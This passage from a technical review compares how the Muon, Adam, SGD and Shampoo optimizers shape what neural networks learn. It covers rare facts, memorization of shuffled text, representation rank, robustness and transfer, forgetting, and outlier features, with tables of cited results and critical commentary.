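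Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, illustrate this with two facts: the capital of France is Paris, and the capital of Italy is Rome. Suppose the first occurs 100 times as often as the second. With squared error, the loss is

½‖o₁ − Ws₁‖² + ½ · 0.01 · ‖o₂ − Ws₂‖²

At W = 0, the negative gradient is o₁s₁ᵀ + 0.01·o₂s₂ᵀ. Its singular values, 1 and 0.01, are the frequencies of the two facts. This is the 100:1 gradient from the start of the report, with each direction now representing one fact. The table shows how much of each fact is in W after one step, with the learning rate set so that W fully stores the French fact.

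| First step | France → Paris | Italy → Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100% | 1% |
| Muon (exact, no momentum) | 100% | 100% |
| Sign step, vectors along the axes | 100% | 100% |
| Sign step, vectors at 45° to the axes | 100% | 0% |

At that learning rate, gradient descent needs 69 steps to get halfway with the Italian fact.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for many facts, with cross-entropy loss and orthogonal vectors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 facts make up 80% of the data, making each of them 16 times as common as each of the others. Take one step of gradient descent just large enough to give each common fact a probability of 90%. Their model implies that each rare fact then has a probability of about 0.2%. One step of Muon brings all 1,000 facts to almost exactly 90%, and the balance persists over further steps. Adam without averaging can match Muon or do much worse,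 depending on the vectors. Wang and colleagues construct a bad case in which the probability of the worst-learned fact goes to zero as the number of facts grows.

### Which parts of a transformer gain from Muon

In a transformer, an attention head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Earlier researchers treated the value, output and feed-forward matrices as the model's associative memory, partly because editing feed-forward weights can change a fact in a trained model.

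If Muon's advantage comes from storing facts, it should appear mainly in the matrices that store them. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
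| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 3.717 | 58% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and both feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The individual gains overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the query and key matrices have as many weights as the value and output matrices. The feed-forward matrices are larger, but using Muon on them in only every other layer, which made the weight counts equal, still produced more than twice the gain of using it on the query and key matrices. A model with 700 million parameters showed the same pattern.

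The total gain of 0.36 is suspiciously large. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 on a different collection of web text and measured a validation loss of 2.974 with Muon and 3.010 with AdamW, a gap of only 0.036. Wang and colleagues, who reported the larger gain, may have stopped training before Adam could catch up, or their Adam baseline may have been weak. Their ranking of the matrices is probably more reliable than the size of the gains.

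### Common and rare people

The same team then measured recall directly, using invented biographies of 32,768 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and workplace. The people are grouped by how often they appear in the data. The most frequent group is one person with 196,608 question-answer pairs. The number of pairs per person halves with each group, down to six, one per fact, for the rarest 16,384 people. The groups grow in size to offset this, so all except the first make up the same share of the data.

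With all three optimizers, the model quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often in the training data. The table shows accuracy on three of the rarer groups after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Accuracy is the share of answers whose first token is right.

| Pairs per person | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 85%, 99.6%, 100% | 31%, 94%, 100% | 16%, 31%, 42% |
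| 24 | 39%, 96%, 100% | 15%, 30%, 89% | 12%, 15%, 29% |
| 6 | 14%, 32%, 98% | 9%, 11%, 26% | 8%, 8%, 13% |

The optimizers differ most on the rarest people, where Muon ended at 98% and Adam at 26%. Muon gave 95% when used only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices, and 29% when used only for the query and key matrices.

Adam was still improving when training stopped. Its accuracy on people with 24 pairs jumped from 30% to 89% in the second half of the run, much as Muon's had earlier. The experiment therefore shows that Muon learns rare facts faster, but not that Adam would fail to learn them with more training.

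Wang and colleagues also made the dataset less uneven, which narrowed the gap in average accuracy between Muon and Adam. The gap nearly vanished when every person appeared equally often. Token frequencies still followed Zipf's law in that balanced dataset, so most of Muon's lead in this task must come from the uneven frequency of whole facts rather than of single tokens.

### Rare classes of images

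Recognizing a new example of a rare class is different from recalling a fact such as a birth date. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this kind of recognition in their study of Muon and imbalanced data. They trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the large classes had 20 times as many images as the small ones. On test images from the small classes, Muon did better than normalized gradient descent or sign descent, both with momentum, and its lead was greatest early in training. The three did about equally well on the large classes.

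Their theory suggests why the lead shrinks. In a linear model with squared error and three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, gradient descent takes 1.9 times as long to get halfway to learning the rarest class as it does for the most common one. For spectral descent, the ratio is 0.8. Both methods end at the same solution, so in this model spectral descent has an advantage only if training stops early.

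With cross-entropy loss, the optimizers no longer end at the same point. In a simulation with 20 classes whose sizes followed Zipf's law, spectral descent reached its best accuracy on the worst class partway through training. Neither normalized gradient descent nor sign descent ever matched that accuracy.

### More facts than dimensions

Requiring orthogonal vectors is a serious restriction, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. If the vectors can overlap, a d×d matrix can in principle store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, work out how much of this capacity each optimizer uses. They draw all question and answer vectors at random and make the frequency of the ith most common fact proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. A fact counts as stored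 if the right answer gets the highest score.

By this standard, gradient descent would have stored the capital of Italy in the two-fact example, because Rome scored only 0.01 but Paris scored zero. However, two random vectors in d dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√d, so if the facts are represented by random vectors, a question about Italy also activates part of the French fact. With d = 1,000, Paris then scores about 0.03, which is higher than Rome's score.

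One step of gradient descent stores a fact only if its frequency is more than about 1/√d of the highest frequency, which is true of the d^(1/(2α)) most frequent facts. Muon shrinks the frequent facts' share of the step, so they interfere less with the rare ones, and it stores about d^(1 + 1/(2α)) facts. For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is 10 facts for gradient descent and 10,000 for Muon. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so they only illustrate how capacity grows with d. Simulations confirmed the predicted growth.

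Newton's method, which uses the full curvature of the loss, stores no more facts in one step than Muon does. But Muon needs large batches to store that many. Neither method can learn facts that are missing from the batch, so with B examples both store at most about B^(1/α) facts. SGD stops benefiting from larger batches at a size of about √d (about 32 in the example), and Muon at about d^(α + 1/2) (about one million).

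Over several steps, Kim and colleagues analyse a simplified update that ignores part of the gradient. The same example then gives:

| Step | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 129,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 256,000 |
| 5 | 46,000 | 403,000 |

From its fourth step on, SGD has learned as many facts as Muon had three steps earlier. Both approach a limit of about d² facts, which is one million here. In this model, Muon again learns facts sooner but does not reach a higher final capacity.

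### Subjects and relations

Even when all facts are equally common, the features that make them up may not be. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) study facts that combine a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital". Every pair of subject and relation occurs equally often. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, for example, each relation occurs in 64 facts and each subject in only 16, so the relation is the stronger feature.

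In a single attention layer without softmax, trained from a symmetric initialization, gradient flow takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, where S is the number of subjects and R the number of relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, that is twice as long. After the model has learned the relations but before it has learned the subjects, it gives answers of the right type for the wrong subject, such as another country's capital when asked for Italy's. Researchers call this the hallucination phase. Under spectral flow, the two learning times are nearly equal.

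Spectral flow also speeds up the end of training. As the right answers become likely, the gradient shrinks, and gradient flow needs roughly ten times as long to make the remaining error ten times smaller. Spectral flow avoids this slowdown because its speed doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size.

Sign descent doesn't learn subjects and relations in a fixed order. Li and colleagues tried eight combinations of orthogonal vectors for subjects, relations and answers. Depending on the combination, learning the subjects took between about 1/√S and √R times as long as learning the relations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same dependence on coordinates made the Italian fact vanish at 45 degrees.

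They also trained a 35-million-parameter language model on 8,192 invented people with six facts each, and tested it with question templates that were not in the training data. Because there were far more people than types of fact, nearly all errors were about the person rather than the type of fact. SGD's error barely fell before step 10,000. Muon's fell much earlier, and AdamW's fell between the two. After step 30,000, all three had similar accuracy.

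### Shuffled text

Fast learning of weak directions can also have a drawback. Liu and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of normal sequences and corrupted ones, whose tokens they had shuffled. Shuffling destroys grammar and meaning, so a model can predict a corrupted sequence only by memorizing it. The researchers gave each model 128 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next 1, 8 or 16 exactly.

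| Measure | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, next token | 93.4% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Clean text, next 8 tokens | 60.3% | 49.8% | 44.8% |
| Clean text, next 16 tokens | 40.8% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Corrupted text, next token | 32.9% | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| Corrupted text, next 8 tokens | 1.3% | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| Corrupted text, next 16 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Final training loss | 2.310 | 1.440 | 1.143 |

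Of the three optimizers, Muon recalled the largest share of the corrupted text and the smallest share of the clean text, while SGD recalled the least corrupted text and the most clean text. The model learned clean text first with all three, but it started to memorize the corrupted text much earlier with Muon. The lower an optimizer's training loss, the worse it did on the clean text, which is the part of the data that has patterns. SGD's loss was twice Muon's.

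Liu and colleagues suggest that Muon's full-rank updates make rote memorization easy, so the model lowers the loss by memorizing before it has fully learned the patterns. They say this may explain why Muon's advantage shrinks when models are fine-tuned on small sets of reasoning problems.

The table supports a tradeoff but doesn't establish this explanation. The scores for clean text also measure exact recall, so they mix knowledge of language with memory of particular passages. Loss on unseen clean text would be a better measure of pattern learning. The models compared also had very different training losses. The model trained with Muon might have memorized more because it was further along in training, although that wouldn't explain why it did worse on clean text.

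### Are rare facts and noise learned in the same way?

In the theoretical models, learning rare facts is the same as memorizing noise. Kim and colleagues pair random question vectors with random answer vectors, so their theorem about storing facts applies equally to storing noise. The biographies are similar. We call what the model learns from them knowledge because the answers count as true, but nothing about an invented name predicts a birth date, so Muon's 98% on the rarest people is also rote memorization.

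Momentum also can't distinguish a fact that occurs once in the dataset from a shuffled sentence that occurs once, because both produce a gradient in one batch and then nothing until the next pass through the data. With momentum of 0.95, which Wang and colleagues used on web text, that gradient loses half its weight after 14 steps.

But some rare patterns have a structure that noise lacks. The classifier recognized new test images from the small CIFAR classes, so it must have learned what these classes look like. The 35-million-parameter model answered questions in unfamiliar wording, so it had learned more than a string of tokens. In both cases, several training examples support the same direction in the weights, whereas the direction for a shuffled sequence is supported only by that sequence. SGD learns such rare patterns slowly, but still before the noise. Muon learns both earlier, with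 a smaller gap between them.

The most plausible explanation is that one mechanism produces both results, but no experiment has tested this directly. The biography runs contained no noise, and the shuffled-text runs contained no planted rare facts. Kunstner and colleagues looked only at training loss, which falls whether a model learns rare facts or memorizes noise. A direct test would put rare facts and shuffled sequences into the same training run, repeat both equally often, ask about the facts in new wording, and compare the optimizers at equal training loss. If Muon's lead over AdamW were the same for both, a single mechanism would be enough to explain it.

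The version of Muon that Kim and colleagues analyse may offer a compromise. It replaces each singular value z by z/√(z² + λ²), which is close to 1 when z is much larger than λ and small when z is much smaller. Raising λ would keep updates small in the weakest directions while still equalizing the stronger ones. This might suppress memorization of one-off noise, but it would also suppress facts that occur only once.

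## Rank, robustness and transfer in trained networks

If Muon learns weak directions sooner than Adam or SGD, networks trained with it should use more directions. Several groups have checked this by training the same architecture with different optimizers and measuring the representations. In the broadest of these studies, Ruan and colleagues also tested whether such networks perform better on damaged inputs and whether their features are more useful for other tasks.

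Ruan and colleagues trained two image classifiers on ImageNet: ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They also trained two GPT-2 language models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and kept the architecture, data and training length the same. For the language models, they compared only Muon and Adam, because SGD trains such models poorly. Most results are averages over three runs, but the larger language model had only one run per optimizer.

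### Damaged inputs

The image test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photos, each at five strengths. For text, the researchers added typing errors: extra letters, missing letters, swapped letters and letters replaced by neighbouring keys. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, noise | 23.15% | 19.75% | 24.51% |
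| ResNet-18, blur | 27.19% | 24.05% | 27.05% |
| ResNet-18, weather | 37.15% | 33.51% | 37.65% |
| ResNet-18, digital effects | 37.75% | 34.46% | 37.56% |
| ResNet-18, all 15 corruptions | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, all 15 corruptions | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, perplexity with typing errors | – | 39.70 | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity with typing errors | – | 33.64 | 31.92 |

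Muon has the best average for every model. On ResNet-18, its overall lead over SGD is 0.3 points, not much larger than the variation between runs, and SGD is slightly ahead on blur and digital effects. Adam is well behind both. On ViT-S, Muon clearly beats both Adam and SGD, and SGD does worst.

These scores don't establish that Muon's features are inherently more robust. A network that classifies clean photos better will usually also classify blurred ones better, and Ruan and colleagues don't report clean accuracy alongside the corrupted scores. On misspelled text, the smaller GPT-2's perplexities correspond to a lead for Muon of about 0.047 in loss. Liu and colleagues measured a lead of 0.036 on clean text, with a similar model but different data. The comparison is rough, but most of Muon's lead on misspelled text could come from its lead on clean text.

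*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) reports accuracy on both clean and corrupted data. Its three networks classify 3D objects from the ModelNet40 dataset, given as clouds of points. EGNN is equivariant to rotation, meaning that its internal representation turns with the object. The only symmetry built into the other two, PointNet and DGCNN, is that the order of the points doesn't matter.

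| Network | Clean, Adam | Clean, Muon | Corrupted, Adam | Corrupted, Muon | Points lost, Adam | Points lost, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.91% | 82.08% | 65.76% | 70.12% | 11.15 | 11.96 |
| PointNet | 84.53% | 87.21% | 72.85% | 75.87% | 11.68 | 11.34 |
| DGCNN | 87.10% | 89.06% | 75.26% | 77.84% | 11.84 | 11.22 |

Networks trained with Muon are more accurate in every comparison, but corruption lowers accuracy by about the same number of points with both optimizers. On this dataset, nearly all of Muon's advantage on corrupted inputs is also present on clean inputs.

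### Margins inside the network

To look for the source of robustness, Ruan and colleagues measured the margin at each layer, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. They got these scores from a linear probe fitted to predict the network's final scores from that layer's activations. At the last layer of ViT-S, where they used the network's own output instead, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Muon also had the largest margin at most other layers of ViT-S and at most layers of GPT-2.

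The difference is tiny in GPT-2 Medium, where the average margin was −3.04 with Muon and −3.07 with Adam. Both margins are negative because many tokens could plausibly come next, so the actual next token often doesn't have the highest score.

A wider margin lets the scores change more before the prediction flips. But robustness also depends on how much corruption changes the scores, which the margin doesn't measure. For example, doubling the output layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any predictions. It's also unclear whether the margins were measured on corrupted or clean data, since Ruan and colleagues refer to corrupted data in the main text and clean data in the appendix. If the data were clean, a 5% wider margin could simply mean that the network fits the task slightly better.

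### Features for other tasks

To test transfer, the same team froze the image networks and trained only a new linear classifier on their last hidden layer. The new tasks were classifying satellite images, flowers, food and cars. Muon had the highest average accuracy in all eight combinations of network and task, though often by less than the variation between runs. Its clearest gains were on ViT-S, where accuracy on cars was 46.4% with Muon, 44.8% with Adam and 40.4% with SGD, and accuracy on flowers was 86.0%, 84.6% and 84.7%, respectively. On ResNet-18, SGD came second on every task, within 1.1 percentage points of Muon.

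All the weights of the language models were fine-tuned on three sets of instructions, always with Adam, so that only the pretraining optimizer differed. The models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity in all six comparisons. On the Alpaca instructions, for instance, the smaller model reached 15.1 after pretraining with Muon and 16.3 after Adam, and the larger one reached 12.2 and 12.5. However, the Muon models also started from a better pretrained state, and in other fine-tuning experiments the models pretrained with Adam do better.

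### More directions, in activations and weights

Ruan and colleagues suspected that Muon's features transfer better because they are more varied. They computed the effective rank of each layer's activations, using each squared singular value's share of the total, and averaged it over layers.

| Model | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 3.39 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2 | – | 11.12 | 16.00 |
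| GPT-2 Medium | – | 28.34 | 29.67 |

Muon has the highest average for every model, but SGD has higher values than Muon in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S. In GPT-2 Medium the gap shrinks from 44% to 5%, with one run each.

The ViT-S values look very low for a matrix that contains the average activation of every ImageNet class. But a network with an effective rank of 1.86 can still use many more than two directions. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the total squared size and 100 others for 0.1% each. The effective rank is then 2.2, although 101 directions are in use. Without the dominant direction, it would be 100. The measure also doesn't subtract the average activation, so a large component common to all classes can produce a value near 1. Adam's low figure may therefore reflect one very strong direction alongside many weaker ones.

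Their own results are also evidence against a simple link between rank and usefulness. In ViT-S, SGD has nearly twice Adam's effective rank but does worse on corrupted images and on images of food and cars. In the language models, Muon's lead in rank almost disappears at the larger size, while its lead in perplexity on misspelled text stays at about 5%.

Muon produces weight matrices with more evenly spread singular values than AdamW does. Liu and colleagues measured the stable rank of GPT-2's weight matrices after pretraining and found an average of 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. They attribute the difference to Muon's updates, each of which has nearly full rank, because the final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all updates.

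On ModelNet40, Stupariu and Manolache found higher stable and effective ranks with Muon in most layers of all three networks. In EGNN's last layer, the effective rank of the activations was about twice as high as with Adam. They don't claim that the higher ranks caused the gains in accuracy. The gains also didn't extend to all their tasks. On molecules, Muon was better than Adam for most properties in one dataset, about equal on a second and worse on a third.

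Muon's solutions were more accurate than Adam's, but the loss around the trained weights was more sharply curved, although a common view holds that flatter solutions generalize better. The largest curvature was 5 to 22 times as high as with Adam, even though plots of the surrounding loss looked smoother. Curvature is hard to interpret, because some rescalings of the weights change it without changing the function the network computes.

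### A model with shared and specific features

Ruan and colleagues also proved that Muon leads to higher rank in a simple model whose classes come in groups, as dog breeds do in ImageNet. There are m groups of n classes, and each class has one fixed input with two parts. The whole group shares one part, of strength a, and the other, of strength b ≥ a, is unique to the class. In ViT-S and GPT-2, the similarities between input embeddings show a comparable group structure.

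The classifier is a single weight matrix that starts at zero. Because all groups and classes play the same role, two numbers, u and v, describe its scores throughout training. u measures how well the classifier separates classes within a group, and v measures how well it separates groups. When v is larger than u, the effective rank of the scores falls as v/u grows.

The shared part makes the directions between groups stronger. Their singular value in the matrix of inputs is √(a²n + b²), compared with b for directions within a group. In gradient descent, this strength counts twice, once in the gradient and once when the inputs pass through the updated weights. Muon removes it from the gradient, so it counts only once. The ratios are:

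- Gradient descent: v/u starts at 1 + a²n/b² and then falls.
- Muon without momentum: v/u = √(1 + a²n/b²) throughout.
- Adam without averaging: v/u = 1 + an/b throughout.

With ten groups of ten classes and a = b, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam, and it starts at 11 for gradient descent. The effective rank of the scores is then about 54 with Muon and 14 with Adam, out of a possible 99.

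The ratio also determines the margin at a given loss. When the training loss reaches 0.5 in this example, the margin is 4.2 with Muon and 3.0 with Adam. Adam's margin is smaller because the closest competing class is always in the same group, and Adam separates classes within a group less at the same loss. Muon's margin stays larger than gradient descent's until the loss falls to about 0.0001 in the example.

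The proof concerns rank and margin on the training inputs. It includes no corruption and no second task, so it doesn't establish robustness or transfer. The comparison with Adam also depends on the coordinates, because the model puts each feature on its own axis. Giving the common directions a smaller share isn't always an advantage. In the routing task, the network needed those directions to generalize.

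### How rank grows with width

A larger network has room for more directions, but it may not use them. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, studied this in GPT-2-style models with about 160 million parameters. They varied the width of the feed-forward layers from one to eight times the width of the rest of the model, and measured the activations inside those layers. Their main measure, hard rank, is

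hard rank = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Like effective rank, it equals k when k directions have equal shares, but small directions count for less. In the example with one dominant direction and 100 weak ones, hard rank is 1.2. Jha and Reagen fitted a power law to the results,

hard rank ∝ widthᵝ

so β = 1 means that doubling the width doubles the rank. They did this separately for three groups of tokens that each make up about a third of the text: the 30 most common tokens, the next 1,215, and the remaining 49,059.

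| Optimizer | β, common tokens | β, middle tokens | β, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Dion, update rank 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Dion, update rank 1/16 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For rare tokens, the fitted curves imply that the widest layers have about 2.5 times the hard rank of the narrowest with AdamW, and 8.3 times with Muon. At 350 million parameters, the exponents for rare tokens were 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon. The difference also remained after a search over learning rates.

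Dion is a relative of Muon whose updates are orthogonal but limited to a chosen fraction of the full rank. When Jha and Reagen lowered that fraction from one half to one sixteenth, the exponent for rare tokens fell from 0.88 to 0.40, about the same as AdamW's. This experiment comes closer to identifying a cause than the comparison between Muon and AdamW, because it changes only the rank of the updates. It suggests that higher-rank updates cause representations to spread over more directions.

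The exact exponents are less certain. Each point comes from a single training run, and a power law fits some of AdamW's results badly, explaining only 36% of the variation for middle tokens. The exponents also depend on architecture. Halving the number of attention heads at the same parameter count raised AdamW's exponent for rare tokens by 0.31, more than half the gap between its exponent and Muon's.

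### Equal budget or equal loss

Ruan and colleagues, like most of the others, gave every optimizer the same amount of training. That is the right comparison for choosing an optimizer, but it makes the features hard to compare. Muon lowers the loss faster, so its network is further along when training stops. Any property that improves as the loss falls will favour Muon, even if Adam would produce the same representations with more training. Ruan and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by comparing the optimizers at equal loss, so it doesn't describe quite the same situation as their experiments.

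In one comparison, Jha and Reagen matched AdamW and the most restricted version of Dion at roughly equal loss by training AdamW for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000, while Dion had 6,000. The study's project page, *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws*, lists perplexities of 30.47 for AdamW and 30.66 for Dion at the standard width. With the longer training, AdamW's exponent for rare tokens fell from 0.44 to 0.18, whereas it should have moved towards Dion's 0.40 if AdamW had merely been slower. For all tokens together, AdamW's exponent fell to 0.03, so extra width barely increased hard rank.

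Equal loss therefore doesn't guarantee equal representations. But this comparison leaves out Muon, which reached a perplexity of 27.90, and AdamW didn't match that even with twice the training. AdamW also saw twice as much text as Dion, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference. Some difference in the amount of training is unavoidable when comparing optimizers at equal loss, because the slower one needs more steps.

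It would be better to compare whole training runs by saving each network at many points and plotting its accuracy on corrupted photos against its accuracy on clean ones. If Muon's curve lay above Adam's, Muon's features would be more robust at the same clean accuracy. Plotting effective rank against loss would similarly separate a difference in representation from a difference in training progress.

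After 6,000 steps, the restricted Dion had a much lower perplexity than AdamW at the standard width (30.66 compared with 34.34), but a similar exponent for the growth of rank with width on rare tokens. An optimizer can thus improve the loss without making rank grow faster with width.

### Shampoo points the other way

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that Shampoo lowered the rank, even though Shampoo without accumulation takes the same step as Muon, which raises it. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on three tasks in turn. Each task used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order.

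After training on the third task, the network trained with Shampoo had a higher average accuracy across the three tasks than the networks trained with SGD and AdamW. The team attributes this lead to less forgetting of the earlier tasks, because they had stopped training on each task when its test error was lowest. The Shampoo network's activations also had a lower effective rank, although all three networks had started from the same weights.

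In a second experiment, a two-layer network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. It kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo.

Pascanu and colleagues attribute both the low rank and the reduced forgetting to less "wasteful movement". Gradient descent computes each weight's update as if the other weights stayed fixed. When several weights can correct the same error, it changes them all, overshoots and must reverse. These detours push the activations into directions that the task doesn't need. Shampoo partly accounts for how weights interact, so it should make fewer detours and leave more directions free for later tasks. The researchers present this as an intuition and compare their experiments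 to thought experiments.

The second experiment fits the account less well. Adam's activations for different digits pointed in more similar directions than Shampoo's did, so Adam's features were less varied. Both results can hold because the first measure subtracts the average activation and the second doesn't. If all activations share a large component, they point in similar directions even when the differences between them spread widely. Such a network could have a low rank by the measure Ruan and colleagues use, which also doesn't subtract the average.

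How researchers measure rank may therefore explain some of the apparent conflict between the Muon and Shampoo results. It can't explain all of it, since Jha and Reagen subtract the average and still find higher rank with Muon than with AdamW.

The tasks also differ. Distinguishing ten digits requires few directions, so a compact representation loses little, whereas text has a long tail of rare tokens. Early stopping may add to the difference, because it ends training before the network uses more directions to fit noise. The language models instead trained for a fixed number of steps.

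Shampoo accumulates gradient statistics that shrink its steps along directions where past gradients were large, which could explain the reduced forgetting. If these statistics carry over to the next task, Shampoo will change the directions that mattered for earlier tasks only slowly. Muon's only record of past gradients is its momentum, which fades quickly.

The statistics are a less likely cause of the low rank. In *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025), the ratio of each update's largest singular value to its average one was close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for SOAP and another Shampoo-style method, and about 12 for Adam. Accumulation makes the singular values somewhat less even, but they remain much closer to Muon's than to Adam's. Accumulation does affect performance. In *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), every version of Shampoo matched or outperformed Muon with exact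 orthogonalization.

Low forgetting does not require low-rank updates either. In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026), a pretrained model learned a sequence of tasks with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. Muon matched or beat methods designed to prevent forgetting, and its updates used 7.0 effective directions, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for AdamW.

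One possible reason, given in *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026), is that each Muon step has a limited spectral norm, which limits how far the step can shift the model's outputs on earlier tasks. This argument is about the size of a step, so it would apply equally to a step along one direction or many.

In *SingularClip* (2026), the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the weights grew more slowly with Muon than with Adam over a series of ImageNet tasks, but it still grew. Limiting that gap directly made Muon more accurate on the later tasks.

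Pascanu and colleagues didn't test Muon, and Ruan and colleagues didn't test Shampoo. We could learn which of these differences matters by running both optimizers on the same digit tasks, with and without early stopping, and resetting Shampoo's statistics between tasks.

### What a high rank can mean

Ruan and colleagues interpret high rank as a sign of rich representations, while Liu and colleagues associate full-rank updates with rote memorization. Pascanu and colleagues consider low rank an advantage because it leaves room for later tasks. These views conflict less than they seem to, because effective rank counts directions regardless of what they represent. A direction that encodes a rare bird species raises effective rank as much as one that encodes a single shuffled sentence.

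A high rank in the weights needn't come from learning. A random 768×768 matrix, the size of many matrices in GPT-2, has a stable rank of about 192, well above the averages Liu and colleagues found for both AdamW and Muon. Muon's weights had the higher average, so they are more evenly spread, but this could come from learned features, noise in the updates or randomness left over from initialization.

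The rank of activations is more informative about what later layers can use. A linear classifier on a frozen network can use only features that the activations still contain, so extra directions can help with a new task. But they help only if the task depends on them, and in the routing task the higher-rank network was the one that failed to generalize.

If networks trained with Muon store both rare patterns and noise in weak directions, they can have richer features and also memorize more. To find out what the weak directions contain, one could keep only the strongest k directions of a layer's activations, gradually lower k, and record which abilities decline first. Lower accuracy on rare classes and new tasks would mean that the weak directions held useful features, while a loss mainly in recall of shuffled training text would mean that they held memorized noise.

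## Outlier features, the neuron basis and interpretability

In many large language models, the same few coordinates of a layer's activations are much larger than all the others for nearly every token. How large these outlier features grow depends on the optimizer. They are defined relative to the coordinate axes, unlike effective rank, which stays the same when all of a layer's activations are rotated because their singular values don't change.

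Outliers interfere with quantization, which stores numbers in 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time, so engineers want to remove them. Outliers also matter for interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. An outlier coordinate might have a meaning of its own, or it might be a by-product of training.

### Measuring outliers

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use kurtosis to measure how far a few coordinates dominate. They compute the root mean square sⱼ of each coordinate over many inputs, and then average over the coordinates:

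kurtosis = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²

The kurtosis is 1 if all d coordinates are equal in size, and d if only one of them is nonzero. Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates, 767 of size 1 and one of size 20. The mean square is 1.52 and the mean fourth power is 209, so the kurtosis is 209/1.52², or about 91. If the outlier were 5 instead of 20, the kurtosis would be only 1.7.

Other researchers compute kurtosis separately for each token. Normally distributed coordinates then have a kurtosis of 3, or an "excess kurtosis" of 0, which is kurtosis minus 3. A network without outliers can therefore have a reported kurtosis near 1, 3 or 0, depending on the definition a paper uses.

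The same example shows why outliers make quantization less accurate. A simple 4-bit scheme rounds every number to one of 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 times a step size, and the largest number determines the step size. With an outlier of 20, the step is 2.9, so all 767 ordinary coordinates round to zero. With 8 bits, the step is 0.16, and the rounding error for an ordinary coordinate is at most 8%.

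A random rotation would solve the problem by spreading the outlier over all coordinates, adding about 20/√768 = 0.72 to each, without losing any information.

### Why the axes should be arbitrary

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list through one matrix and adds its output to the list through another. If we choose any rotation R and replace the list h by Rh, every reading matrix W by WRᵀ, and every writing matrix W by RW, the rotations cancel and the network computes the same function in different coordinates. This design favours no particular set of axes, so a large feature should spread over all of them.

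Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the features in a transformer's residual stream lined up with the coordinate axes, which researchers call having a privileged basis. The model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6. Per-token kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution, but a random rotation of the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3.

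Something in training must break the symmetry, and the update rule is an obvious candidate. If we rotate a writing matrix, its gradient G becomes RG, and the optimizers respond differently:

- SGD: −ηRG = R(−ηG), so the step rotates with the weights.
- Muon: RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ, so the step is −ηRUVᵀ, which is also the old step rotated.
- Adam without averaging: sign(RG) is generally different from R·sign(G).

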